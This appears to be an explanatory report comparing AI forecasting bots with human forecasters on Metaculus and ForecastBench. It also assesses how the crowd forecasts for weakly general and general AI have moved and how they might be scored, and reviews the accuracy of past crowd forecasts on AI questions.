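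In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects from elections to company results. Ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus pays because of their strong records, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It picked a team of the ten best bots based on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through good luck on the 99 used to compare the two teams. It combined each team's forecasts as it does for the Community Prediction, but without recency weights.

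With only two sides, the Peer score on a binary question is 100 times the difference between their log scores. A score of −20 means that if the Pros gave the outcome 80%, the bots typically gave it about 65%. At −1.25, the bots' figure would be 79%. These are the bot team's average scores against the Pros in each round:

| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
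| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest score with a p-value of 0.935, which determines the interval in the last row. The Pros have scored higher in every round, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. The change between spring and summer 2026 could also easily be due to chance.

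The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four rounds, then closed most of the gap in less than a year. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), an outside study of the earlier period, reached a similar conclusion after testing 12 language models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The models did significantly worse than Metaculus' experts, although the best model's Brier score was 0.135, compared with 0.149 for a human crowd on a different set of questions.

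An average near zero can hide large differences on particular questions. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots scored +3.47 on numeric questions, −2.51 on binary questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, although only nine questions were multiple-choice.

The Pros have a clearer lead as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, with average scores from 20.6 to 25.3, compared with 20.5 for the highest-ranked bot. In summer, four Pros beat every bot and six finished in the top ten.

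Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. In summer, the top ten scored −0.26, while Wilson reports that all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The median of a large group depends on its typical member, and many of the bots were weak.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

Other reports from 2026 are more favourable to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. (He treats questions about AI progress as an exception, which a later section discusses.)

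The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting. Half of the test's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

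FutureEval also found no significant difference in 2026, so the two tests differ only in who was slightly ahead. That difference may come partly from their questions. FutureEval's bots did best on numeric questions, and on many ForecastBench questions it helps to look up data and calculate how often something has happened before.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench are also old, since the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered other questions later, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the test compares improving AI systems with human skill measured only once. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. In FutureEval, by contrast, the Pros and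 the bots answered the same questions in the same season.

ForecastBench also has its own version of the copying problem. On market questions, most AI systems and the superforecasters saw a recent market price before they answered. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what they would have scored by simply repeating it. The scale is a rescaled Brier score, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50:

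| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Most of the score on these questions therefore reflects information already in the market price. FutureEval hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so it is a better test of independent judgment.

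In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete on the ordinary leaderboard with anyone who wants to take part. de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that an AI system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, before the summer Cup had ended, bots held five of its top ten places, including first. He compares these results to exhibition matches.

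The Cup's time-averaged scores reward constant updating, which is easy for a program, and its bots can see the Community Prediction after the reveal. Luck also matters near the top of a leaderboard. Lu cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a somewhat noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

The human opponents also differ, because anyone can enter the Cup, while Metaculus selects and pays its Pros. In the same spring that Preseen came third in the Cup, its highest-ranked bot in FutureEval finished behind nine of the ten Pros.

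## Can a forecast of general AI be judged while its question is open?

The contests between bots and Pros last a few months, so their forecasts are soon scored. Metaculus' two best-known AI questions have been open since 2020 and could stay open until about 2200. Until they resolve, the crowd's accuracy can only be judged indirectly, from dates that have already passed, from how the forecast has moved, and from substitutes for the missing outcome.

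One of the two is the question on weakly general AI. The other, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has a harder list of tests. Barnett (2020) wrote it seven months after the weakly general AI question opened.

### What a system would have to do

Nobody can grade a forecast that leaves its event undefined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), makes this complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is just "AGI 2027". Metaculus' questions avoid this problem by requiring a single unified system to pass every test on a list.

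| Condition for weakly general AI | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Almost certainly met |
| Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Score reached, but one condition is hard to check |
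| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

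Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that the reader has to work out, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Mollick's credit to GPT-3 looks premature, because OpenAI reported 78% for that model on Winogrande, the best-known large set of such sentences, and 87.5% for GPT-4. Models have improved so much since then that this hardly matters now. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but outsiders can't check what a company trained its model on.

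The main dispute is over the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can keep looking for a weakness, while an exam doesn't adapt to the system taking it. Metaculus' administrators have read the condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, which would make it a stricter test than the five-minute chats behind the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. A judge could also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its company's rules forbid, since the chatbot would refuse and most people would answer. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to stage an equivalent.

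Montezuma's Revenge awards points only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. Specialised programs have explored the whole game, but they needed far more than 100 hours of practice and can't do any of the other tests. One trader in Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on "no" because of this game and the requirement for a unified system.

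"Unified" means, for example, that the system can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game. Critics have objected that a company could train an existing language model further on just these four tasks. The resulting network would do everything on the list but would be no more general than before, and possibly less. The question might also stay open for years after a much more capable system exists, because nobody had run the Atari test on it.

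Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria for general AI. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to unmask it and the participants can exchange text, images and audio;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many fields, compiled by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
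- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

Current models can handle the exam questions and the programming, so the remaining requirements are the long Turing test and the model car. The car is more contentious, because a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would change the economy without resolving the question.

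Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, lists three ways it can resolve: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a committee vote. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." That statement falls short of the second route because it mentions none of the four criteria. Bauschard (2026) also points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that it is a claim about history, and that OpenAI had not tested Astra for AGI and found that it passed. Metaculus still had the question open on 6 December 2026.

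### How the medians have moved

The table gives the median on each date, with the interval in brackets where Metaculus showed one.

| Date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038) |
| June 2025 | 7 Feb 2027 (20 Nov 2025 to 4 Dec 2029) | |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030) | |
| September 2025 | 16 Apr 2027 (10 Jan 2026 to 19 May 2030) | |
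| Mid-October 2025 | 15 Aug 2027 (12 Mar 2026 to Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
| 26 February 2026 | | Apr 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| 6 December 2026 | | 15 Apr 2030 |

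A copy of Metaculus' list of AI questions stored on 26 October 2026 has exactly the same medians and intervals as the copy from 26 July. The forecasts of two crowds of about 1,800 people are unlikely to have stayed the same for three months, so the October copy is probably an old page stored again. September 2027 is therefore best read as the crowd's forecast in July.

The changes were much larger in earlier years. In 2020, the median forecast date for general AI was roughly 50 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was about 2031. For weakly general AI, the median date moved about a decade earlier within a few weeks in the spring of 2022, after Google and DeepMind announced several strong new models.

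Between June and July 2026, the median moved almost ten months earlier for weakly general AI and more than two years earlier for general AI. The question on weakly general AI gained 65 comments between the two dates, compared with 52 in about the previous seven months. Because the Community Prediction gives so much weight to recent forecasts, a few dozen active people could have caused most of the change.

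### What the spot scores will grade

None of the medians in the table will affect a spot score. The spot time for both the general AI and weakly general AI questions is two days after opening, which was 25 August 2020 for general AI. The forecasts that will count were made a few months after GPT-3 came out for general AI, and before it came out for weakly general AI.

Those scores will show who had good judgment about AI in 2020, but not whether the crowd was right to expect weakly general AI in February 2027 or September 2027. A forecaster who joined in 2025 and predicted the exact month would get credit only in the time-averaged score, and very little there because of truncation.

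Metaculus showed no spot time for general AI in February 2025 but did by October. It may have added the spot times years after the first forecasts, or it may have only started displaying them.

### Dates that have already passed

Readers can begin to check the early part of each curve. In every 2025 row with an interval, the crowd gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving before a specific date, and these dates ranged from 2025 to March 2026. All of them passed with the question still open. So did 18 October 2025, the crowd's median when a user created the Manifold market on "weak AGI".

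This counts only slightly against the crowd, because an event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times out of four. The rows are also all forecasts of the same event, by many of the same people, so they don't count as separate failures.

The CRPS can score the part of a forecast that covers past dates, because it adds up a penalty for each date, and the penalties for past dates will stay the same whenever the event happens. If the June 2025 curve rises in straight lines between its quartiles, its penalty had reached about a month by 26 July 2026. Statisticians call data that stop before the event "right-censored", and a score that stops at a cut-off date remains proper if that date is chosen in advance.

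Partial scoring can only penalize forecasts for being too early. Someone who said in 2025 that weakly general AI would never arrive has a perfect partial score so far, and will keep it until a system passes the tests.

### Does movement show error?

In the table, the crowd's date for general AI moves from 2030 to 2033 and back in under two years. That alone doesn't show that the crowd forecasts badly, because good forecasters change their minds when they learn something. Movement shows error only if it is predictable or if there is too much of it.

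A forecaster's probability for a fixed event, such as "weakly general AI before 2028", may rise or fall over the next month, but on average it should stay the same. If she says 30% today and expects to say 40% next month on average, she already has reason to say 40% now.

A second rule says how much it should move. Measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p₀ is today's probability and p₁ is the next one, then for a rational forecaster

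expected value of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − expected value of p₁(1 − p₁).

The expected squared movement of a forecast equals the expected drop in its uncertainty. Suppose a test result next month will move a forecaster from 30% to either 50% or 10%, with equal chances. The squared movement is 0.04 either way. Her uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) for a forecast of p, is 0.21 now and will be either 0.25 or 0.09. Those average 0.17, so the expected drop is also 0.04.

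Over a question's life, the expected total is therefore p(1 − p), where p is the opening forecast. A forecaster who went from 30% to 70% and back twice before the question resolved No would have moved by 4 × 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.73 in total, when her expected total was 0.21. Because the total can't be negative, a rational forecaster would reach 0.73 or more at most 0.21/0.73, or 29%, of the time. A total this large on a single question is grounds for suspecting that she wasn't rational, but doesn't prove it.

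The crowd's published quartiles give a rough path for a real case. Drawing straight lines between them gives these chances that weakly general AI arrives before 2028:

| Date | Chance before 2028 |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 58% |
| July 2025 | 56% |
| September 2025 | 56% |
| Mid-October 2025 | 53% |
| June 2026 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 54% |

The squared movements add up to about 0.023, nearly all from the last two steps. The uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.244 to 0.248, so the crowd moved without becoming surer. But 0.023 is only a tenth of the total that a rational forecaster at 58% would expect before the answer came, so these figures don't show that the crowd overreacted. The six snapshots also miss any movement between them.

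Larger samples leave some doubt. Across 199 Metaculus questions about AI, the average squared movement in the second half of each question's life was 0.0219, while the uncertainty removed was 0.0144. For 5,335 questions on all topics, the figures were 0.0238 and 0.0191. Crowd forecasts on AI questions therefore moved about 50% more than the rule predicts, but the differences were not statistically significant. On 33 resolved AI questions, excess movement correlated with worse Brier scores (0.36), but this was one of 17 correlations checked for the AI questions, so it could easily be due to chance.

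Some bad forecasters can also satisfy the rule. Someone who stays at 50% has no movement and removes no uncertainty, so the two match exactly until the question resolves. If everyone starts from the same mistaken view of AI and updates it sensibly, their movements can appear to satisfy the rule for years.

### Why a median date should drift

These rules apply to the probability of a fixed event, but not to a median date, which a rational forecaster can expect to move further into the future.

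Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing the tests each year until it passes. The median date for a pass is then about 3.1 years away. After a year without a pass, it is still 3.1 years away, so the median date has moved a year later. The forecaster knows in advance that this will happen every year the system doesn't pass, and she has made no mistake when it does.

Her probability for a fixed period follows the rule. At the start, the chance of a pass within five years is 67.2%. It drops to 59.0% after a year without a pass and jumps to 100% if there is one. The drop of 8.2 points has an 80% chance and the rise of 32.8 points has a 20% chance, so they cancel out on average, but people see only the drops while a question stays open.

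If the only news is that general AI has not yet arrived, the new median should be the date at which the old forecast's cumulative probability is halfway between its value today and 100%. Comparing the new median with that date is a better test of the table than comparing the medians directly. Metaculus had a median of 4 April 2030 for general AI in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in December 2026. The older forecast had put about 26% of its probability before December 2026, so the passing of time alone would have moved the median to the date at which that forecast reached 63%. On a straight line between the old quartiles, that date is in the middle of 2034, but the real curve probably rises faster just after its median, which would make it about 2033. The crowd's median in December 2026 was therefore three or four years earlier than the passing of time alone would have made it.

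The same calculation for weakly general AI moves the median from 7 February 2027, as forecast in June 2025, to the spring of 2029 as of late July 2026. The actual median by then was September 2027, seven months later than in June 2025 but more than a year earlier than this benchmark.

Some of the gap may come from confident forecasters who keep postponing their predicted dates, because they regain their full weight each time they enter a new one. The gap therefore doesn't prove that forecasters became more optimistic.

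The fall in the forecast date from 2020 to 2024 is harder to defend. The crowd's probability of general AI by 2040, for example, rose a long way, and a sensible forecaster shouldn't expect their forecasts to keep moving in one direction. But any forecaster can meet one long run of surprises, and a bet that the trend would continue would have failed at least once, when the date moved later, to 2033, during 2025.

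### Grading against a later crowd

Proxy scoring replaces the missing outcome with a later crowd forecast. With the Brier score, a forecast p gets (p − q)², where q is that later forecast, and lower scores are better. If one forecaster says 30% and the crowd later says 50%, her proxy score is (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04. Another forecaster who said 45% gets a better score of 0.0025. If the event then doesn't happen, their Brier scores on the actual outcome are 0.09 and 0.2025, so the first forecaster ends up with the better score.

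Another version calculates the Brier score each forecast would get on average if the later crowd's probability, q, were correct. For the 30% forecast, that is 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. This score is always higher than the simpler version's by q(1 − q), which is 0.25 here, so both versions rank the forecasters on a question the same way.

The later crowd doesn't have to be exactly right for this to work. If its errors are random and unrelated to the forecasts being graded, they add the same amount, on average, to everyone's score. To keep the errors unrelated, a forecaster should not be part of the crowd that grades her.

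Jens Witkowski, Pavel Atanasov, Lyle Ungar and Andreas Krause set out the theory in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* in 2017 and tested it on data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. With few questions, proxy scores were about as useful as ordinary scores for telling good forecasters from bad ones. A good crowd's probability is a less noisy measure of skill than a single outcome, because an event with a 30% chance will sometimes happen.

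Proxy scoring fails when the crowd has a lasting bias. Suppose the true chance of an AI milestone is 70%, but everyone has read the same sceptical articles and the crowd says 50% both now and next year. A forecaster who says 50% gets a perfect score of 0, while one who correctly says 70% gets 0.04, the same as one who says 30%. The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs, because a forecaster who believes 70% but expects the crowd to stay at 50% gets the best score by entering 50%.

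The choice of date also matters, as it does for a spot score. The crowd's June 2025 forecast of 58% for weakly general AI before 2028 has a proxy score of 0.0225 against the crowd of June 2026 and 0.0016 against the crowd a month later. Waiting helps only to the extent that new evidence has appeared in the meantime.

### Grading against another group

Reciprocal scoring uses two groups that work separately. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and is scored on how close she comes. If the other group is careful and well informed, she has a reason to work out the true answer, because it is the best guide to theirs.

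Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed the method in 2021. On questions that later resolved, people rewarded this way forecast about as accurately as people rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, where some questions ran to 2100, too long to wait for the answers. One of the tournament's questions was about general AI, with criteria much like Metaculus's.

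The groups must not see each other's forecasts, which is difficult to arrange on this subject because anyone can look up the Metaculus median. If each group knows the median and expects the other to use it, everyone can enter it and score well without thinking about AI.

The result also depends heavily on who the other group is. The institute's LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters defines AGI as a system that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee reports that the panel's median was 2050 in the spring of 2026. In June, the Metaculus median for general AI was February 2033. The difference in definitions doesn't explain the 17-year gap, because Metaculus requires a robot and LEAP requires no physical work, which should make the Metaculus date later. A Metaculus user who forecast 2033 would look far too early if she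 were graded against the panel. If she knew the panel's views, she would enter a date near 2050 whatever she believed.

The method cannot detect a bias that both groups share. If the true chance is 70% and both groups settle on 50%, everyone gets a perfect score. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and AI experts both expected slower progress than occurred, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either group is right.

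### Questions that resolve sooner

Related questions with nearer dates have an advantage over both methods because forecasts on them can be checked against real outcomes. If the same people forecast AI test scores, product releases and general AI, their record on test scores and releases is some evidence of how far to trust their forecasts of general AI.

The best candidates are questions about the conditions themselves. A system must learn Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play to count as weakly general, so the chance of weakly general AI by a given date can't be higher than the chance that a system meets this condition by then. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* allows less than 30 minutes of play, so the weakly general question could resolve first.

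The median date on that question moved nine months later in about eleven months. In December 2024 it was 27 July 2025. In a later entry Metaculus showed 28 February 2026, and in November 2025 the median was 29 April 2026. A constant yearly chance of success would produce much the same pattern, so the shift isn't in itself a sign of error. The small crowd is a bigger concern. The number of forecasters rose only from 58 to 62, and in December 2024 the lower quartile was a date four months in the past.

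Other questions are less closely connected but will resolve soon. The one on the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 should have an answer within weeks. Another asks when an AI program will be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. In October 2025, the median forecast for that question was January 2031, as listed on the page for Barnett's question. By June 2026, Metaculus gave a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. The two events aren't the same, but the change suggests that the January 2031 forecast was too late.

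Comparing related questions can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and in July 2026 the median was 28.1. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the crowd's date for general AI. Taken literally, the crowd expected superintelligence before an AI that met the requirements for general AI, which include assembling a model car. The gap was almost three years on the figures that Metaculus showed on 30 October 2025.

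The discrepancy could have innocent explanations. Medians of two uncertain quantities don't add up to the median of their total, and only 357 people had answered the question on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. The forecasters may also believe that robots will lag behind. Still, the discrepancy is a reason to read the general AI date as a forecast of when AI will pass one list of tests, including one with a robot, rather than when it will overtake people.

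It is unknown how far a good record on short questions carries over to long ones. Alexander points out that AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions may fade on other kinds, and the same applies to human crowds. A shared bias will show up in the short questions only if it affects them too. Results on benchmark questions should reveal within a year or two if everyone underestimates how fast models improve, but they won't reveal if everyone forgets that somebody has to organise a two-hour Turing test and pay the judges.

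## How accurate have crowd forecasts on AI questions been?

Metaculus' crowd has done better than uninformed guessing on AI questions that have resolved, but clearly worse than on other subjects. Most of the evidence comes from questions that resolved by mid-2023, many of them before ChatGPT's release. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since then, so this evidence is a better guide to the crowd's past skill than to its present one.

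### The first 64 questions

In July 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon collected 259 AI questions from Metaculus and found 64 that had resolved and had some bearing on AI progress. He graded the crowd's forecast as it stood a quarter of the way through each question's life, which counted every question once and avoided forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

Of the 64 questions, 41 asked whether something would happen by a certain date, usually within a few months. The crowd's Brier score on them was 0.203. Its probabilities implied that about 17 of the 41 events would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%. Dillon considered this only weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress, because AI questions are related and one slow year can cause many of them to resolve No.

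The Brier score alone doesn't reveal this error. The crowd scored 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities would have expected to score 0.2032. When most forecasts are below 50%, the score improves if fewer events happen. Suppose a crowd gives each of ten events a 40% chance. If four happen, as forecast, its score is 0.24. If only two happen, its score improves to 0.20, although its probabilities were twice as high as they should have been.

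Progress was faster than forecast on eight of 16 numeric questions and slower on the other eight. Only two outcomes fell inside the crowd's interval, when about eight should have. If the intervals were calibrated and the questions unrelated, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 500. Both outcomes inside the interval were counts of research papers, which people can forecast fairly well by extending a trend. On other questions, forecasters failed to anticipate things that had little to do with AI research, such as cryptocurrency miners driving up the price of graphics chips, or nobody attempting a particular benchmark.

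The remaining seven were date questions. They resolved early for a reason that says little about the crowd, as explained below.

### A tournament on AI progress

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of AI questions from Metaculus, which ran them as a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the Metaculus Prediction, the site's model-based forecast, as it stood when each question closed.

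Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numeric and date questions on Metaculus. A flat forecast, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, scores 0. If the logarithm has base 2, the forecasts typically gave the actual outcome about 1.6 times the probability density that a flat forecast would, compared with 4.5 times across all numeric and date questions.

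A few extreme scores have a large effect on this average. It would be 0.93 without the two worst-scoring questions and 0.37 without the four best. The two worst were both about how much graphics-chip computing power a dollar would buy, and the same price spike threw off both forecasts.

The comparison with 2.17 is also somewhat unfair. In the discussion of *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a Metaculus researcher pointed out that many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Of the 69 questions, 32 closed that early, and none closed less than four months before resolving. The tournament's closing scores therefore measure the accuracy of forecasts made well before the outcome, whereas a typical closing score may be based on a forecast from the last few days.

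Prieto found no sign that accuracy depended on the time between a question's closing and its resolution, but the tournament was too small to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval includes changes in the score of about 0.7 in either direction for each extra year, which is as large as the average score.

About 70% of the forecasts did better than a flat one. Even someone with perfect knowledge can do no better, as the same researcher showed with the sum of two dice. A forecaster who knows the exact probabilities gives less than one in eleven to each of the totals 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12. A flat forecast gives one in eleven to every possible total, so it beats hers whenever one of those six comes up, which is a third of the time.

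As a whole, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. Separating the benchmark questions from the others gives a different picture:

| Subject | Questions | Faster or higher than the interval | Inside the interval | Slower or lower than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark records | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Research papers, computing power and the economy | 37 | 0 | 21 | 16 |
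| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

Of the 69 outcomes, 31 fell inside the interval, close to the 34 or 35 that a calibrated forecaster would expect. The forecasts look calibrated overall only because they were too low on benchmarks and too high on almost everything else.

One benchmark question, on recognising objects in pictures, shows how the low forecasts came about. The forecast interval ran from 57.3 to 57.6 (rounded to one decimal place), very near the record at the time. About a month after the question closed, a paper set a new record, and the question resolved at 58.7. A record can't fall, so forecasters who see no news for a few months may put nearly all their probability on no change.

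Prieto also graded an earlier series of AI questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Metaculus had recruited some of its top forecasters and experts in AI safety to answer them. Their average log score was 1.766 on 11 numeric or date questions, much better than in the tournament. On 23 binary questions it was 0.246, which in base 2 corresponds to typically giving the actual outcome a probability of 59%. The small samples make it hard to tell whether these forecasters were more skilled or had easier questions.

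### Metaculus' own study

In May 2023, Metaculus published *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, which covered all of the site's resolved AI questions. The 64 binary questions had forecasts from 2,052 people, and the 88 numeric or date questions had forecasts from 1,114. Many of the numeric or date questions probably came from the tournament. Metaculus averaged each question's score over the period from the first forecast until the question closed.

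| Forecast | Brier score, 64 binary questions | CRPS, 88 numeric and date questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge (50%, or a flat curve) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Metaculus rescaled every question's range to a length of 1 so that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) could be compared across questions. The crowd's CRPS of 0.096 is therefore roughly as bad as forecasting a single value and missing by a tenth of the range.

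Metaculus concluded that the crowd did better on numeric and date questions than on binary ones. Lower scores are better, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference because a forecaster with no knowledge would score 0.172 on numeric and date questions and 0.25 on binary ones. The conclusion still holds relative to these baselines, since the crowd's score was 44% below the baseline on numeric and date questions and 17% below it on binary ones.

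When Metaculus redrew samples from the 88 questions at random, the crowd did as badly as the flat forecast in less than 0.1% of the samples. But a flat forecast is easy to beat if the question's writer chose a range much wider than anyone thought plausible.

The model was ahead on binary questions but slightly behind on the others. Metaculus' researcher explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the numeric and date questions where it did worst, and that extremizing made the overconfidence worse.

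A reader noted that Metaculus had a conflict of interest in grading itself and asked for the data, and the researcher referred them to the site's public data feed. An outside analysis from April 2023 had found a Brier score of 0.210 for the crowd on 64 AI questions, almost the same as Metaculus' own figure. It found a score of 0.160 for the model, well below Metaculus' 0.182, and neither source explains the gap.

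### Was the crowd "near chance"?

Metaculus wrote its study partly in reply to a March 2023 analysis, which had described the crowd's AI forecasts as close to random because they had a Brier score of 0.237 on Metaculus' track-record page. Metaculus objected that this score covered only a small subset of its AI questions. But it covered the site's "artificial intelligence" category, which had about 46 resolved binary questions, or most of the 64.

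Metaculus' other arguments are stronger. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score worse than 0.207 on any question where the true chance is between 30% and 70%, so a poor score may mean that the questions were hard. Metaculus also simulated the outcomes of the 64 questions many times, assuming that the crowd's average probability on each question was exactly right. The crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

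The simulation shows that the crowd may have been well calibrated, but it doesn't directly test whether the crowd did better than chance. A simpler model, in which every forecast is either 75% or 25%, can address both points. In this model, a forecast on the right side of 50% has a Brier score of 0.0625, and one on the wrong side has a score of 0.5625.

| Forecasts on the wrong side, out of 64 | Brier score | Interpretation |
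|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.188 | Expected if the forecasts are calibrated |
| 18 or 19 | about 0.207 | The crowd's actual score |
| 24 | 0.250 | No better than always saying 50% |
| 32 | 0.313 | Expected if the forecasts contain no information |

The crowd was wrong only 18 times. Forecasts made with no information would have less than a one in a thousand chance of doing that well, so the crowd clearly knew something about AI.

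It is less certain that the crowd's probabilities were more useful than assuming 50% every time. In the model, five or six more mistakes would have eliminated the crowd's advantage. A crowd with a long-run score of 0.25, the same as always assuming 50%, would have about an 8% chance of doing this well on 64 questions. So the crowd knew more than "near chance" implies, but 64 questions were too few to show how useful its probabilities were.

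The crowd has been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. On 1,735 binary questions of all kinds, its time-averaged Brier score was 0.127, about what a calibrated forecaster who always said 85% or 15% would expect. To expect the crowd's score on AI questions, that forecaster would have to say 71% or 29% every time. Part of the gap comes from the crowd making less confident forecasts about AI. In Dillon's sample, its probabilities were close enough to 50% that even perfect calibration would have given a score of about 0.20.

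### How accuracy changed with time

Brier scores from Metaculus' "artificial intelligence" category in 2023 appear to show the crowd losing its advantage about six months before resolution:

| Time before resolution | Questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
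| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

A year before resolution, the crowd did slightly worse than someone who always said 50%. But the rows cover different questions, as in the earlier table for all topics, and the 13 questions in that row may differ from the other 33. If the crowd's score at resolution was 0.24 on those 13 questions and 0.18 on the rest, the average would be about 0.197, almost exactly the figure in the table. In that case, the crowd's score on the 13 questions would have fallen only from 0.254 to 0.24 in the final year, and most of the apparent improvement would come from adding easier questions.

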